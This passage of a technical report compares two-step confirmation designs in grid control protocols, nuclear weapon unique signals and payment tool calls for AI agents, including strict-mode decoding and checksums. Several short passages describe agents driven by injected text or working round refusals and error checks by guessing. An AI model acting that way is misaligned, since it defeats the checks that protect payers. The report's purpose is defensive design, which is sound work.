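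4. If the two agree, the control centre sends an "operate" message with the same details.
5. The device checks that the message matches the selection and has the next sequence number, and that the timer has not run out. Only then does it act.

If the operate message arrives too late, the device returns the code for a timeout. If it has no matching selection on record, it returns a different code and does nothing. The final reply confirms only that the device accepted the command. The control centre has to read the breaker's position to learn whether it moved.

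IEC 61850, a newer standard for substations, also lets a client reserve a breaker by selecting it. While the breaker is selected, the device rejects other clients' attempts to select it, so two operators can't interfere with each other partway through a command. The selection expires after a set time, so a crashed computer can't block the breaker indefinitely.

The standard has a basic and an enhanced form of the procedure. In the basic form, the select request specifies the breaker but not whether to open or close it, so the second step could contain the wrong direction without contradicting the first. In the enhanced form, the select request also includes the direction, and the device compares it with the later command. This is an example of binding, which ties a confirmation to the exact action confirmed. The device also monitors the breaker and reports whether it reached the intended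 position.

A device can also end the selection after a single operation, so an accidental repeat of the operate message has no effect. CapLease, a system for AI agents, similarly permits one execution per confirmation.

### The cost of the second step

Both standards also allow direct operate, in which the device acts on a single message. Its main advantage is speed. If a request and its reply take 0.3 seconds over a slow radio link, direct operate takes 0.3 seconds and select-before-operate takes 0.6. An operator switching a line for maintenance will hardly notice the difference. But a protective relay, which disconnects a line during a short circuit, has only a fraction of a second to act and cannot wait for an exchange with a distant control centre. It trips the breaker itself, either over a wire or with a fast local message that needs no selection.

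The two methods also fail differently:

| What goes wrong | Direct operate | Select-before-operate |
|---|---|---|
| An error changes the breaker number in one message | The wrong breaker may move | The echo or the second message fails to match, and nothing moves |
| A delayed command arrives minutes late | The device may still act on it | The selection has expired, and the device refuses |
| The control computer crashes between the steps | Does not apply | The selection expires, and nothing moves |
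| The network loses the command | Nothing moves | Nothing moves |
| The operator chooses the wrong breaker | The wrong breaker moves | The wrong breaker moves unless the operator notices in time |
| An intruder controls the computer that sends commands | The intruder can move any breaker within reach | The same |

Checksums on each message catch most transmission errors. They matter in DNP3 because the code for "operate" is 4 (100 in binary) and the code for "direct operate" is 5 (101), so one flipped bit could turn the second half of a two-step command into a complete one-step command. A device configured to refuse direct operate for important breakers is safe from this error even if the checksum misses it.

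The last two rows depend on who or what performs the second step. In some control rooms, an operator selects a breaker, sees on the screen which one the device has selected, and then presses a separate button. The pause gives the operator a chance to notice a mistake. But software can also send both messages after one click. The open-source program opendnp3, for example, has a function called SelectAndOperate that performs the whole exchange. The exchange still protects against corruption on the line and late delivery, but it happens without a pause for the operator to reconsider the decision.

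An AI agent given such a function would have the same limited protection. If one token in the breaker number were wrong, both messages would contain the error, the echo would match, and the device would operate the wrong breaker. Giving the agent separate select and operate tools would help only if something compared the selected breaker with the original request between the two calls. The agent could do this by reading the echo, but it might repeat its mistake. A person or a separate program with its own copy of the request would be a more independent check.

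### Malware that performed both steps

Shortly before midnight on 17 December 2016, an attack on a substation near Kyiv cut power to part of the city for about an hour. The following June, the security company ESET published an analysis of malware it called Industroyer, which it considered very likely to have caused the outage. Industroyer contained modules that used the grid's command protocols as a legitimate control computer would, so it did not need to exploit a flaw in them.

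One module used IEC 104, a protocol common in European grids that has its own version of select-before-operate. A single bit in the command marks it as "select" or "execute". According to ESET, the module went through a range of addresses at the substation and sent select and execute messages to change the state of the equipment it found. It then kept switching that equipment in a loop. Because the malware sent both messages itself, the second step gave no protection.

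Another module used IEC 61850 and searched the local network for devices that controlled breakers and switches. The standard lets a client read which command procedure such a device uses, so an attacker with network access would not need to guess whether a breaker required one step or two.

Select-before-operate was meant to protect an honest sender from errors, not to keep out an intruder with this kind of access. To resist an attacker, the device must be able to tell who is sending the command, and later extensions to the grid protocols add cryptographic authentication for this. But malware on an authorized computer may be able to use that computer's keys. An agent acting on injected text poses the same problem, because it holds genuine credentials.

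### Stopping is usually easier than starting

Engineers often require two steps to start a hazardous operation but only one to stop it. A factory press may require the worker to hold down two buttons to start it, one with each hand, while a single emergency button stops it. Releasing the emergency button does not restart the press; that requires a separate command. Similarly, NASA's rules require an operator to take two independent actions to override the software, but the software must be able to put the system into a safe state and must react in time to prevent a hazard.

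Command protocols make comparable exceptions. IEC 61850 lets a client cancel its selection with one message. Under a CCSDS procedure, a spacecraft accepts messages only in the right order, but controllers can bypass this procedure when trying to recover a spacecraft in trouble. Without the bypass, recovery could be impossible if the spacecraft can no longer report which message it expects next.

Making an action easier to stop than to start makes sense when a needless stop does little harm and a needless start could be disastrous. For an agent, one objection might be enough to hold a payment, while releasing it might require two approvals. A mistaken objection would delay the payment, but the money would still be there.

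However, "off" is not always the safe state. NASA's guidance gives "power off" as one example of a safe state, but switching off the orientation system caused the loss of Phobos 1, which would have been safe with its solar panels facing the Sun. Opening a breaker protects a line during a short circuit, but an attacker can black out a city by opening breakers on healthy lines. A flight termination system stops a rocket by destroying it, which is why NASA wants three inhibits when a crew is on board. An agent's "stop" command needs the same scrutiny. Cancelling a draft payment is harmless, but shutting down a server or revoking an administrator's access could itself be irreversible.

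## The unique signal in nuclear weapons

Separate arm and fire commands protect against one stray signal, but a burning aircraft can send many stray signals through a weapon's wiring. Sandia National Laboratories, which designs the arming, firing and safety systems of US nuclear weapons, therefore looked for an arming command that an accident would be extremely unlikely to produce. In the early 1970s, its engineers developed the unique signal, a sequence of simple events that opens a mechanical lock inside the weapon. Modern designs use a sequence of 24 events.

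### Accidents that resemble an intended drop

With early nuclear weapons, crews kept a capsule of nuclear material apart from the bomb until just before use. *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices* (Plummer and Greenwood, 1998) explains that this became impractical during the Cold War, when weapons had to be ready at once. Designers then built the nuclear material into the weapon and relied on electrical safety switches. Small motors powered by 28 volts from the aircraft turned most of these switches. In a fire, that voltage could easily reach a motor by another route.

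Analysts had assumed that melting solder would break the circuits, or that a short circuit would turn the weapon into a dud. *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell, 2011) reports that later tests showed wiring and circuit boards behaved unpredictably in accidents, and that some short circuits could lead to more dangerous faults.

A bomb falls in much the same way whether a crew drops it deliberately or loses it, so sensors that detect a weapon's flight did not reliably distinguish an accident from deliberate use. On 24 January 1961, for example, a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina. Two nuclear bombs fell from it, and the parachute of one opened. Sandia therefore wanted a signal that showed a person's intent to use the weapon.

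Neither bomb at Goldsboro exploded. Plummer and Greenwood count 32 accidents with US nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980, none of which caused even a partial nuclear detonation. This record is weak evidence that the unique signal works, because the first locks that used it date from the early 1970s and the oldest US weapons still had no such locks in 1998.

### A lock that allows one attempt

Spray and Cooper (1992), in *The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons*, compare the signal to a list of directions through a maze. Each step offers two ways to go, only one is right, and there is no turning back. Each direction is an event, with the value A or B. On a wire, a short pulse could stand for A and a long pulse for B. An invented pattern, half as long as a real one, might be:

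A B B A A A B A B B B A

The lock, which engineers call a stronglink, typically stores the pattern as a row of steel teeth. It works as follows:

1. The stronglink starts closed and keeps energy away from the parts that could cause a nuclear detonation.
2. When an event matches the current position in the pattern, the mechanism moves forward one position.
3. When the other kind of event arrives, the mechanism locks in a safe state. No later signal can move it forward or return it to the start.
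4. An input that is neither an A nor a B has no effect.
5. After the last correct event, the stronglink opens a path for the energy.

With the invented pattern, a damaged cable that delivered A B B B would move the mechanism three positions and then lock it. A source that produced A and B at random would get through ten events once in 1,024 attempts, and through all 24 events of a real pattern once in about 16.8 million (2²⁴) attempts.

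That figure would mean little if a fault could cause repeated attempts. Some weapon systems checked a stored copy of the pattern before it reached the stronglink, and reported "correct" or "incorrect" as a single bit. Cooper (2002), in *Mathematical Aspects of Unique Signal Assessment*, warned that damaged electronics could use this bit to test one pattern after another and send only the correct one to the stronglink. His rough estimate of 20 milliseconds per test would allow 130 million attempts in a month. A random source would be expected to produce a particular 24-event pattern about eight times in that many attempts.

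Sandia's first stronglink of this kind allowed resets because its users needed to reverse the arming. Its designers compensated with a longer pattern of 47 events and a slow mechanism. Spray and Cooper point out that such a device can only rely on delay for safety, since a fault will succeed given enough time.

Locking at the first error means that an error in a legitimate signal also disables the weapon. If noise changed one event in 100,000, about one legitimate attempt in 4,200 would fail, and nobody could reset the lock remotely. That may be acceptable for a weapon that nobody expects to arm by mistake and then need a minute later, but it would be a serious problem for a company that pays thousands of invoices a day.

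### Two locks and the target of one in a million

Since 1968, the US government has required that an accident have no more than a one-in-a-million chance of causing a nuclear detonation. (A separate limit, one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime, applies in normal conditions.) Sandia's engineers decided that no single safety device could achieve this in an accident. They planned two independent safety subsystems, each with its own stronglink and unique signal, and each with a failure rate well below one in a thousand:

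1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

Cooper warns that this multiplication "is not defensible unless the two subsystems are independent". If 1% of the failures in one subsystem had a cause that also made the other fail, the combined rate would be 10⁻³ × (0.01 + 0.99 × 10⁻³), or about 1.1 in 100,000, which is about eleven times the limit.

Sandia tried to reduce common causes of failure by having different people design the two stronglinks and giving them different operating principles. Sandia Lab News (2013) compares one such pair to the doors of a vault, with an electrical shutter in one and a magnetic shutter in the other. The two patterns must also be unrelated. If they were identical, a fault that generated one would need only a stray connection to open both locks. Sandia's rules also exclude pairs of patterns that resemble each other once A and B are swapped in one of them, because the inverter,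 a common electronic component, performs that swap.

Real weapons did not always have this separation. In one design from the late 1970s, the crew's signal drove the first stronglink and also helped generate the signal for the second, because the military supplied only one signal. Cooper calls this an interim solution that compromised the independence of the two subsystems. Sandia preferred a design that required two separate signals from people.

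Nobody can confirm a rate of one in a million by experiment. Donnell notes that the tests would destroy the weapons, and that no number of them could cover every possible accident. The case for the unique signal therefore rests mostly on mathematical and engineering arguments. Cooper treats his figures as useful for comparing designs rather than as accurate predictions.

### When one event makes the next more likely

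With ten events, a random source would already succeed less than once in a thousand attempts. Sandia used 24 because accidental signals are not random, and because the one-in-a-thousand limit also has to cover cases where an impact or fire breaks the lock or carries energy around it.

Sandia uses patterns with 12 As and 12 Bs because a bias towards either letter makes them harder to generate. An unbiased random source would produce 23 As followed by one B as rarely as any other pattern of 24 events. But a fault that produced A 23 times out of 24 would generate that pattern about once in 64 attempts.

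Equal numbers of As and Bs are not enough, because the alternating pattern A B A B A B also has them. Spray and Cooper describe how a loose live wire swinging between two contacts could generate this pattern perfectly. Sandia therefore also balances the neighbouring pairs, so that AA, AB, BA and BB each occur five or six times.

Cooper shows the value of this with a comparison between two short patterns:

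- four events of four types: A B C D
- eight events of two types: A B B B A B A A

If every event is random, both are equally likely to arise by accident, since (1/4)⁴ = (1/2)⁸ = 1/256. Cooper then considers the worst fault in which each event depends on the one before it.

In A B C D, every letter has only one successor. A fault could therefore always follow A with B, B with C and C with D. It would only have to begin with A, which happens a quarter of the time:

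1/4 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1/4

In the longer pattern, A is followed by B twice and by another A once, while B is followed by each letter twice. No fixed rule about successors can generate all of these pairs. The best a fault can do is to match their proportions, following A with B two-thirds of the time and B with either letter half the time:

1/2 × (2/3)² × 1/3 × (1/2)⁴ = 1/216

The longer pattern is 54 times less likely to arise under these conditions, although the two patterns looked equally safe when the events were random. The longer pattern is safer here because it repeats the same two values in different contexts.

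For a balanced pattern of 24 events, the same worst case gives a chance of about 1 in 8 million, only about twice the random figure. Dependence can be more complicated, and Cooper allows for this with a rough upper estimate of 1 in 40,000, still well below 1 in 1,000.

Events can also depend on each other through a hidden shared cause. *Unique Signal Mathematical Analysis Task Group FY03 Status Report* (Cooper, Johnston and colleagues, 2003) gives the example of a coin with heads or tails engraved at random on each side. Each toss on its own is equally likely to come up heads or tails, but the chance of two heads in a row is 3/8 instead of 1/4, because a quarter of such coins have heads on both sides. The chance of heads followed by tails is only 1/8. With a new coin for each toss, both chances would be 1/4.

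Cooper and colleagues also concluded that the patterns in service were more vulnerable to dependent processes than Sandia had thought. Even a carefully chosen pattern can have a simple source that nobody has considered. Cooper had found that adding three regular oscillations could reproduce one of the real patterns. Another of his examples passed the numerical tests but differed in only one position from the output of a common five-stage circuit. Engineers also examine candidate patterns by eye and may reject one simply because it makes them uncomfortable. Fewer than two dozen of the 16.8 million possible patterns are usable.

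### Eleven telephone calls

If an accident can deliver the whole pattern at once, the order of its events gives no protection. Stan Spray, one of the engineers who developed the unique signal, explained this with the example of a phone message. Suppose a control centre has to send a critical message by phone, and the message is "Albuquerque". A crossed line could connect the receiver to somebody else's conversation, where someone might happen to mention Albuquerque. Nobody can prevent that or reliably estimate how often it happens.

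If the control centre instead makes eleven calls and sends one letter in each, a single crossed line can supply at most one letter. An accidental message would need eleven crossed lines, each with the right letter at the right time. ("Albuquerque" would still be a poor pattern, because it uses seven different letters and some of them have only one successor.)

The analogy became relevant in the 1980s, when digital links began to replace wires between aircraft and weapons. A wire carries the signal's 24 events as pulses, one after another, but a single 32-bit computer word can hold all 24. Communications engineers were tempted to pack them this way for efficiency. One misdirected message or one read from the wrong memory location could then have delivered the entire signal. Sandia National Laboratories' *Dependence effects in unique signal transmission* (1988) noted that analysts often neglected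 dependence when estimating such risks.

In September 1989, after a technical review, three Sandia directors set out the laboratory's policy in a letter, which required the 24 events of each signal to travel "as one event per message". The directors wanted to avoid having to analyse how the communication system would behave in an accident. An aircraft contains too much wiring and software for anyone to predict how it will all behave in a crash. If the communication system never holds more than one event, nobody has to make that prediction. Sending 24 short messages puts a negligible load on a modern data link.

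Spray and Cooper give two further rules for everything between the operator and the stronglink. It must not store any part of the pattern, and it must treat every event the same way, without counting events. They also suggest checking for hidden copies of the pattern by identifying which components would need to change if the pattern changed. Any such component contains some information about the pattern.

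Spray and Cooper recommend storing the pattern in a separate object, such as a memory key, which the operator inserts only when the crew is to use the weapon. Until then, the aircraft does not contain the information needed to arm the weapon. Crews train with a different pattern, because equipment might keep a trace of the real one.

### Why the pattern had no encryption or error correction

Cooper's rules forbid encrypting or error-correcting the pattern as a whole, although both normally make a message safer. Error correction would turn some wrong patterns into the right one. A receiver that corrected one wrong event out of 24 would accept 25 patterns instead of one, so a random source would succeed once in about 670,000 attempts instead of once in 16.8 million. The correcting device might also need to contain information about the pattern, which a fault could release.

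Encryption usually works on blocks of data. If a block held several events, a single operation would produce all of them. Encrypting the pattern would also change the sequence sent through the system, and the new sequence might lack the balance engineers built into the original.

Spray and Cooper do allow both methods within a single event. For example, a digital word that stands for A can include error-correcting bits, as long as the system processes each event separately and by the same rules. Error correction makes an individual A easier to generate by accident, but the protection comes from the order of the events and doesn't depend on individual events being rare.

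### Many events from one choice

Cooper describes three designs from outside Sandia that appeared to follow the principle but lost most of its protection. Their designers had not had to meet the requirement for accidents. All three designs relied on a probability that was correct only if a large number of events or tests were independent.

| Design | Chance of accidental success if everything is random | An easier route to failure |
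|---|---|---|
| 47 events from eight keystrokes | 2.3 in 10 billion | Some keys tend to follow others: about 4 in 1,000 |
| 48 events from five keystrokes | 1 in 281 trillion | Only odd and even matter: 1 in 32 |
| 429 software tests | about 1 in 10¹²⁹ | One stuck bit passes every test |

The first design used a 16-key keyboard. Each keystroke gave a number, and a circuit generated that many events of one type before switching to the other type for the next keystroke. The operator pressed eight keys to produce 47 events. The designers' analysts treated the keystrokes as independent choices among 16 keys, so they put the chance of entering the correct sequence at random at (1/16)⁸, or 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰.

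Cooper changed the assumptions slightly. The sequence used only seven different keys, and the layout of the keyboard could make some of them more likely to follow others. With a probability of 1/2 for four of the transitions and 3/4 for the other three, he obtained

1/7 × (1/2)⁴ × (3/4)³ ≈ 0.0038

or nearly 4 in 1,000, more than ten million times the original figure. Cooper does not claim that this is the true rate. His point is that such a small change in the assumptions should not be able to alter a safety figure so much. His colleague Perry D'Antonio asked the analysts whether surrounding the keyboard with many more unused keys would make it even safer.

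The keyboard also gave the stronglink fewer chances to lock. Most wrong sequences of 47 events, including a simple alternation of A and B, could not come from eight keystrokes. On a plain wire, a fault that produced such a sequence would have locked the device almost immediately. Spray and Cooper described this keyboard as in use in 1992, so their criticism applied to existing equipment as well as proposals.

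In the second design, software turned five keystrokes into two patterns of 24 events, one for each stronglink. When Cooper traced the program's steps, he found that the result depended only on whether each key was odd or even, so 3,125 of the 100,000 possible five-digit entries would have unlocked both stronglinks. Two subsystems that were supposed to be independent also shared the same five keystrokes. The designers had not intended this, and the program's complexity had hidden it.

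The third design added 429 software tests before any part of the signal could reach the weapon. The tests covered switch positions, message addresses, the computer's current phase of operation and similar conditions. Its designers assumed that a random fault would pass each test half the time, and so would pass all of them with probability 2⁻⁴²⁹. But every test ended with the computer subtracting a reference value from the value under test and checking the same flag bit, which was 0 if the two matched. If that bit became stuck at 0, all 429 tests would pass. OpenTitan's guidelines warn about the same weakness.

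Sandia's engineers had considered and rejected other shortcuts in the 1970s. One was to choose a single unusual electrical waveform and forbid designers to use it for anything else. This "forbidden format" would have required control over every device that might ever be connected to a weapon, because one appearance of the waveform would have been enough.

### A long confirmation from a language model

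If an agent had to write a 24-word phrase before each payment, the phrase might work more like the keyboard than like 24 separate events, because a language model tends to finish a phrase it has begun. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent wrongly begins the phrase in one payment out of a million, and that it then writes each further word with a probability of 0.999. A complete but mistaken confirmation appears at a rate of

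10⁻⁶ × 0.999²³ ≈ 0.98 × 10⁻⁶

The 23 extra words have prevented only about 2% of the errors. If the words had been independent events, each with two equally likely values, they would have made the error eight million times rarer.

Sending one word per message would not fix this by itself. An agent can normally see its earlier messages when it writes the next one, so a wrong start can still determine what follows. Software could hide the earlier messages, but each word would still come from the same model reading the same invoice, so the replies would tend to share errors. Experiments on models that check their own work would have to measure how much of the error is shared.

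Sandia's calculations cannot supply an error rate for an agent, because a language model is not a passive channel like a cable. A cable carries whatever event reaches it and has no information about the next one, but a language model with the confirmation phrase in its instructions has the whole pattern available, and its training has made it good at completing patterns. It may also look for another way to finish its task after a refusal.

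Spray and Cooper's test for hidden copies is still useful here. If changing the confirmation phrase means changing the agent's instructions, the system already contains the phrase that is supposed to check it. The equivalent of the memory key would be a code the agent does not have until a person or a separate program supplies it for a particular payment. An accidental error could then begin a payment but would be very unlikely to complete it.

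Locking at the first error may transfer more easily to AI agents. Many programs respond to a faulty tool call with an error message and let the agent try again. For an irreversible action, the receiver could instead cancel the request and refuse further attempts until a person has reviewed it. Locking matters more against an agent than against a random fault, because an agent can use the error message to correct its next attempt. As with the stronglink, harmless errors would also trigger the lock, so some legitimate payments would be stopped.

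The unique signal offers no protection against someone who wants to arm the weapon and can send signals to it. Its pattern was usually unclassified, and Spray and Cooper describe the tamper seals on the operator's console as a precaution against a "friendly fiddler", not a determined adversary. Nuclear weapons have separate security devices to prevent unauthorized use. An agent's confirmation phrase would likewise offer no protection against injected text that gets the agent to output the phrase.

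## A payment tool call, field by field

Unlike a nuclear stronglink, which accepts one pattern out of 16.8 million, a payment tool has to accept millions of different payments. A small error in a payment call therefore usually produces another payment that somebody might have intended. Designers can expose such errors by adding fields that must agree with each other or with the receiver's records.

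Suppose that an agent has to pay an invoice for £1,250.00 from an invented supplier, Harrow Paper Ltd. The bare call is the one from the start of this report:

`{"tool": "pay", "account": "40718325", "amount": "1250.00"}`

The payment call takes about 23 tokens. This estimate and the later ones assume that a token holds up to three digits, as in several common models, and that each field's name and punctuation take five tokens. The account number is then split into the tokens 407, 183 and 25.

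### Schemas and strict mode

Developers describe a tool to a model with a JSON schema, which lists the tool's fields and the values each may take. For the invoice, it might include:

```
"account": {"type": "string", "pattern": "^[0-9]{8}$"}
"amount":  {"type": "string", "pattern": "^[0-9]+\\.[0-9]{2}$"}
```

The account must have eight digits. The amount must have at least one digit, then a decimal point and two more digits.

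Without further measures, the model reads the schema as part of its prompt and usually follows it. OpenAI and Anthropic also offer a strict mode, which enforces the schema by constrained decoding. According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025), the company released its version for testing in November 2025 and for general use in February 2026. Constrained decoding works in four steps:

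1. The provider's software compiles the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for valid text.
2. Before each token, it works out which tokens could continue the text validly.
3. It sets the probability of every other token to zero.
4. It scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, and samples from them.

If A is the set of allowed tokens, each of them gets the new probability

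p′(w) = p(w) / Σ_{v in A} p(v)

Strict mode prevents many harmless but annoying failures. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* gives the example of a booking system that needs a number of passengers. Without strict mode, a model might write "two" or put the 2 in quotation marks. With it, the model has to write a plain 2.

Anthropic's *Structured outputs* lists exceptions to strict mode. A refusal, or a response that reaches its length limit, may not match the schema. If a payment call stopped after `"amount": "125` and a repair program closed the quotation mark, the receiver would see a payment of £125. Checking the amount against the pattern again would catch this, because the two decimal places are missing. OpenAI's *Function calling* warns that strict mode is also off when a fine-tuned model makes several calls at once.

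### Errors that strict mode hides

A receiver can detect an error only if the error makes the output invalid. Constrained decoding prevents invalid output, so it can make a mistake undetectable without correcting it.

Suppose the agent has written 1250 and the next token should be a decimal point. The model gives the decimal point a probability of 0.9990, a stray letter 0.0009 and another zero 0.0001. Strict mode rules out the letter, which raises the decimal point's probability to about 0.9999 and leaves the zero's almost unchanged. So far the constraint has helped, because nearly all of the letter's probability went to the correct token.

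If the model samples the zero, it writes 125000, leaving out the decimal point, and would normally then close the quotation mark. A receiver that checked the pattern would reject this amount. In strict mode, however, the model can't close the quotation mark yet. It has to write another digit or a decimal point, and the most natural way to finish is 125000.00. The receiver then gets a valid request to pay £125,000.

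A spending limit can go wrong in a similar way. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* lists `maximum` as a rule that a schema can impose on a number. If the limit is £2,000 and the invoice is for £9,250, the payment should be refused. But a decoder that enforced the limit digit by digit would let the model write 925 and then block the final zero, and the agent would pay £925. Anthropic's strict mode doesn't support numerical limits. Most of Anthropic's software libraries instead move the limit into the field's description, and some also check the finished response against it, so they can still reject 9250.

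Constraints can also change a decision. Suppose a field allows only "approve" and "reject", but the model would have written "refuse" with a probability of 0.90, "approve" with 0.06 and "reject" with 0.04. After the decoder has removed "refuse", the probabilities are

- approve: 0.06 / 0.10 = 0.6
- reject: 0.04 / 0.10 = 0.4

The model assigned a 94% probability to not paying, but now approves more often than not. Greedy decoding would approve every time. Such a large mismatch is unlikely in real models because they receive the permitted words in advance, and Anthropic adds an explanation of the format to the prompt. It is more likely when none of the options fits. OpenAI warns that a model may make up values if the input is unrelated to the schema, and suggests telling it to return empty fields in that case.

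A required field `"confirm": true` is the extreme example. If the schema allows no other value, the decoder writes "true" with probability 1 whatever the model's own scores were, so the field contains no information. If the schema also allowed "false", the field could carry up to one bit, but by that point the model has written the rest of the payment, and "true" is the obvious completion.

OpenAI advises developers to "make invalid states unrepresentable", and gives `toggle_light(on: bool, off: bool)` as an example of what to avoid, since a model could set both to true. However, the second field helps detect errors. "On" is (true, false) and "off" is (false, true), which differ in both fields, so a single wrong value produces a contradiction that the receiver can reject. With only one field, a single wrong value switches the light the wrong way. OpenAI's advice is sensible for a light, where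 a wrong setting does no harm, but less so for a payment.

A reasonable compromise for irreversible calls is to constrain the call's structure but not its values. Strict mode can guarantee that the call has an account field and an amount field, each containing text. The receiver then checks the values against the patterns, limits and list of approved suppliers. If the list is in the schema instead, every slip in the account number produces an approved supplier's account number. Checking the list at the receiver would catch the slip, and would stop an attacker from adding a new payee just as the schema does.

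### What the accuracy figures measure

OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* reported in August 2024 that a GPT-4o model with strict mode matched complex schemas in 100% of tests, while an older GPT-4 model without it scored under 40%. The gap reflects both strict mode and the newer model, which OpenAI had also trained to understand schemas better. The tests checked only the form of the output, so a correctly formatted call that paid the wrong account would have passed.

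The evidence on whether constraints make the values less accurate is weaker. BoundaryML's *Structured outputs create false confidence* argues that they often do, and shows GPT-5.2 misreading a receipt for 0.46 of a unit of bananas with OpenAI's structured outputs. But BoundaryML makes a competing tool, and one receipt doesn't show how often such errors occur. OpenAI acknowledges that structured outputs can contain mistakes, and warns in its guidance on custom grammars that a constrained model may produce text that is valid in form but wrong in meaning.

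For a payment system, the useful figure would be the share of valid calls that have the wrong payee or amount. Neither company's documentation gives this figure.

### Check digits in a bank account number

An international bank account number (IBAN) contains two check digits, which a bank calculates from the rest of the number. If Harrow Paper's account is at an invented British bank with the code WEST and branch number 654321, its IBAN is

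GB72 WEST 6543 2140 7183 25

The check digits are 72. The receiver checks them as follows:

1. It moves the first four characters to the end: WEST 654321 40718325 GB72.
2. It replaces each letter with a number, from A = 10 to Z = 35: 32142829 654321 40718325 161172.
3. It divides the resulting 28-digit number by 97. The remainder must be 1, as it is here.

Changing one digit by *d* changes the long number by *d* × 10ᵏ, where *k* depends on the digit's position. Since 97 is prime and divides neither *d* nor 10, the remainder always changes. Swapping two different neighbouring digits *a* and *b* changes the number by 9 × (*a* − *b*) × 10ᵏ, which 97 doesn't divide either. The check therefore catches every error of these two kinds, which are common when people type.

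A language model can change a whole token at once. If it writes 280 instead of 183, the account number becomes 40728025, and the remainder is still 1 because the two values differ by 97. Nine of the 999 wrong values for that token, just under 1%, pass the check. A random number passes about once in 97 times.

The check digits work well against a language model's slips for two reasons. They came from the bank by way of the invoice, so the model only has to copy them. They also come near the start of the IBAN, so by the time the model makes a mistake in the account number, it has already written 72 and can't change it to fit.

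Strict mode could undo this protection if the check were built into the decoder, which is possible because a grammar can keep track of a remainder with only 97 possible values. If the model wrote 193 instead of 183, the only ending that would bring the remainder back to 1 is 92, so the decoder would block the correct ending, 25. The agent would then pay account 40719392, which has two errors and passes the check. If the receiver ran the check instead, the model could finish with 25, and the receiver would reject the number because of the first error.

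Error messages can create a similar problem. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of an open standard for connecting models to tools, recommends that applications show such errors to the model so it can correct itself. If an agent responded to "invalid account number" by guessing, its guesses would pass the check once in 97 attempts on average, and ten guesses would have a nearly 10% chance of including one that passed. An agent that could run code could calculate new check digits for the wrong account. The receiver should make the agent read the invoice again, and stop the payment after a second failure.

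### Capital letters in an Ethereum address

An address on the Ethereum blockchain consists of 40 hexadecimal digits. The original format had no check digits to catch typing errors. Fourmilab (2021) recounts that people used these addresses anyway and made the mistakes one would expect. A mistyped address can be worse than a mistyped bank account number, because the address may belong to nobody and no bank can return the money.

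*ERC-55*, also known as EIP-55 (Buterin and Van de Sande, 2016), added a check to addresses without making them longer. The original format ignored capitalization, so capitals could hold extra information, as John D. Cook's *Retrofitting error detection* (2025) explains. The sender's software computes a hash of the address, a fixed scrambling that gives a completely different result if any digit changes. It then capitalizes each letter in the address where the hash digit in the same position is 8 or more.

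A wrong address has a different hash and so needs different capitals. For each position, the chance that the character looks right anyway is

10/16 + 6/16 × 1/2 = 13/16

because a numeral always passes and a letter has the right case half the time. For all 40 positions, the chance is

(13/16)⁴⁰ ≈ 0.000247

or about 1 in 4,000. That is roughly 40 times better than an IBAN.

Addresses with fewer letters have less protection. One of the test addresses in the standard has only six, so if an error changed one of its numerals to another numeral, the wrong address would pass about once in 64 times. With 15 letters, the average number, the chance would be 1 in 2¹⁵, or 1 in 32,768. The average chance across all addresses is higher than that because some have few letters.

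An agent can also lose the checksum's protection by writing an Ethereum address entirely in lowercase, if the receiver still accepts that older form. Anthropic's strict mode doesn't guarantee the capitalization of values chosen from a list, and Anthropic advises developers to ignore case when comparing them. Developers who do this with Ethereum addresses also ignore the checksum, because it is encoded in the capitalization.

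A checksum doesn't show whether an address belongs to the right payee. The IBANs of fraudsters and other suppliers also have correct check digits. *ERC-1191* (Rizzo, 2018) addresses one version of this problem, in which a valid address copied from an Ethereum test network passes the ordinary check on the main network. It proposes including the network's number in the hash, so that the address's capitalization would be wrong on any other network.

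### The name, the amount and the balance

The agent can add the payee's registered name to catch a valid account number that belongs to someone else. The receiver compares "Harrow Paper Ltd" with the name on the account, as British banks do with their Confirmation of Payee service. If a wrong token has turned the account number into a stranger's, the names won't match.

The name gives less protection if the agent has several invoices in its context. An error at the start of the account number could lead the model to copy the number of another supplier, Harrow Print Ltd, and then that supplier's name. The two fields would match because a model tends to continue what it has begun, as it does with a confirmation phrase. The name also doesn't help if a fraudster sends an invoice with a matching name and account. A supplier register that the agent can't edit is a more independent source to check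 against.

Writing the amount in words as well as digits, as people do on cheques, would expose a missing decimal point. The receiver would compare 125000.00 with "one thousand two hundred and fifty" and reject the call. But the model may write the words to match the wrong figure, and if it took the wrong total from the invoice, both forms will be wrong.

The individual items on an invoice are a better source of redundancy, because the model has to read them from a different part of the page. An example in Anthropic's documentation has two widgets at $150 each and a setup fee of $200, with a total of $500. Software can do the addition itself:

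2 × 150 + 200 = 500

A misread total would then disagree with the items unless the model had misread one of those too, by the same amount.

The agent can also state the balance it expects after the payment. If the company's account holds £9,590.55, the field would contain 8340.55, and the receiver compares this with its own calculation. The check also catches an identical second call made after the first payment has gone through, because that would leave £7,090.55. It won't catch the repeat if the agent reads the new balance before trying again. It also won't catch a payment to the wrong supplier, which leaves the same balance as paying the right one.

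It may also cause many false alarms in a busy account. If other transactions arrive at random, once a minute on average, and the agent takes ten seconds between reading the balance and paying, the receiver would reject about 15% of correct payments because the balance had changed.

The model writes each field after seeing the ones before it, so the order of the fields affects how they depend on one another. OpenAI's strict mode produces fields in schema order. Anthropic's puts required fields before optional ones, so a designer who wants the balance calculated before the amount must make both fields required.

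### A code from a prepare call

Splitting the payment into two calls gives the receiver a chance to contribute something the model couldn't have written in advance. The first call describes the payment:

```
{"tool": "prepare_payment",
 "iban": "GB72WEST65432140718325",
 "payee_name": "Harrow Paper Ltd",
 "amount": "1250.00",
 "amount_words": "one thousand two hundred and fifty",
 "balance_after": "8340.55"}
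```

The receiver checks the details, stores them and returns a random one-time code without moving any money. The agent completes the payment with a second call:

`{"tool": "commit_payment", "code": "K7QD2M"}`

With six characters from an alphabet of 32, an invented code has about a one-in-a-billion chance of matching a particular payment. A stray second call will therefore almost certainly send no money, and a first call on its own only stores the payment. Because the second call contains only the code, the agent can't change the payee or the amount between the two steps.

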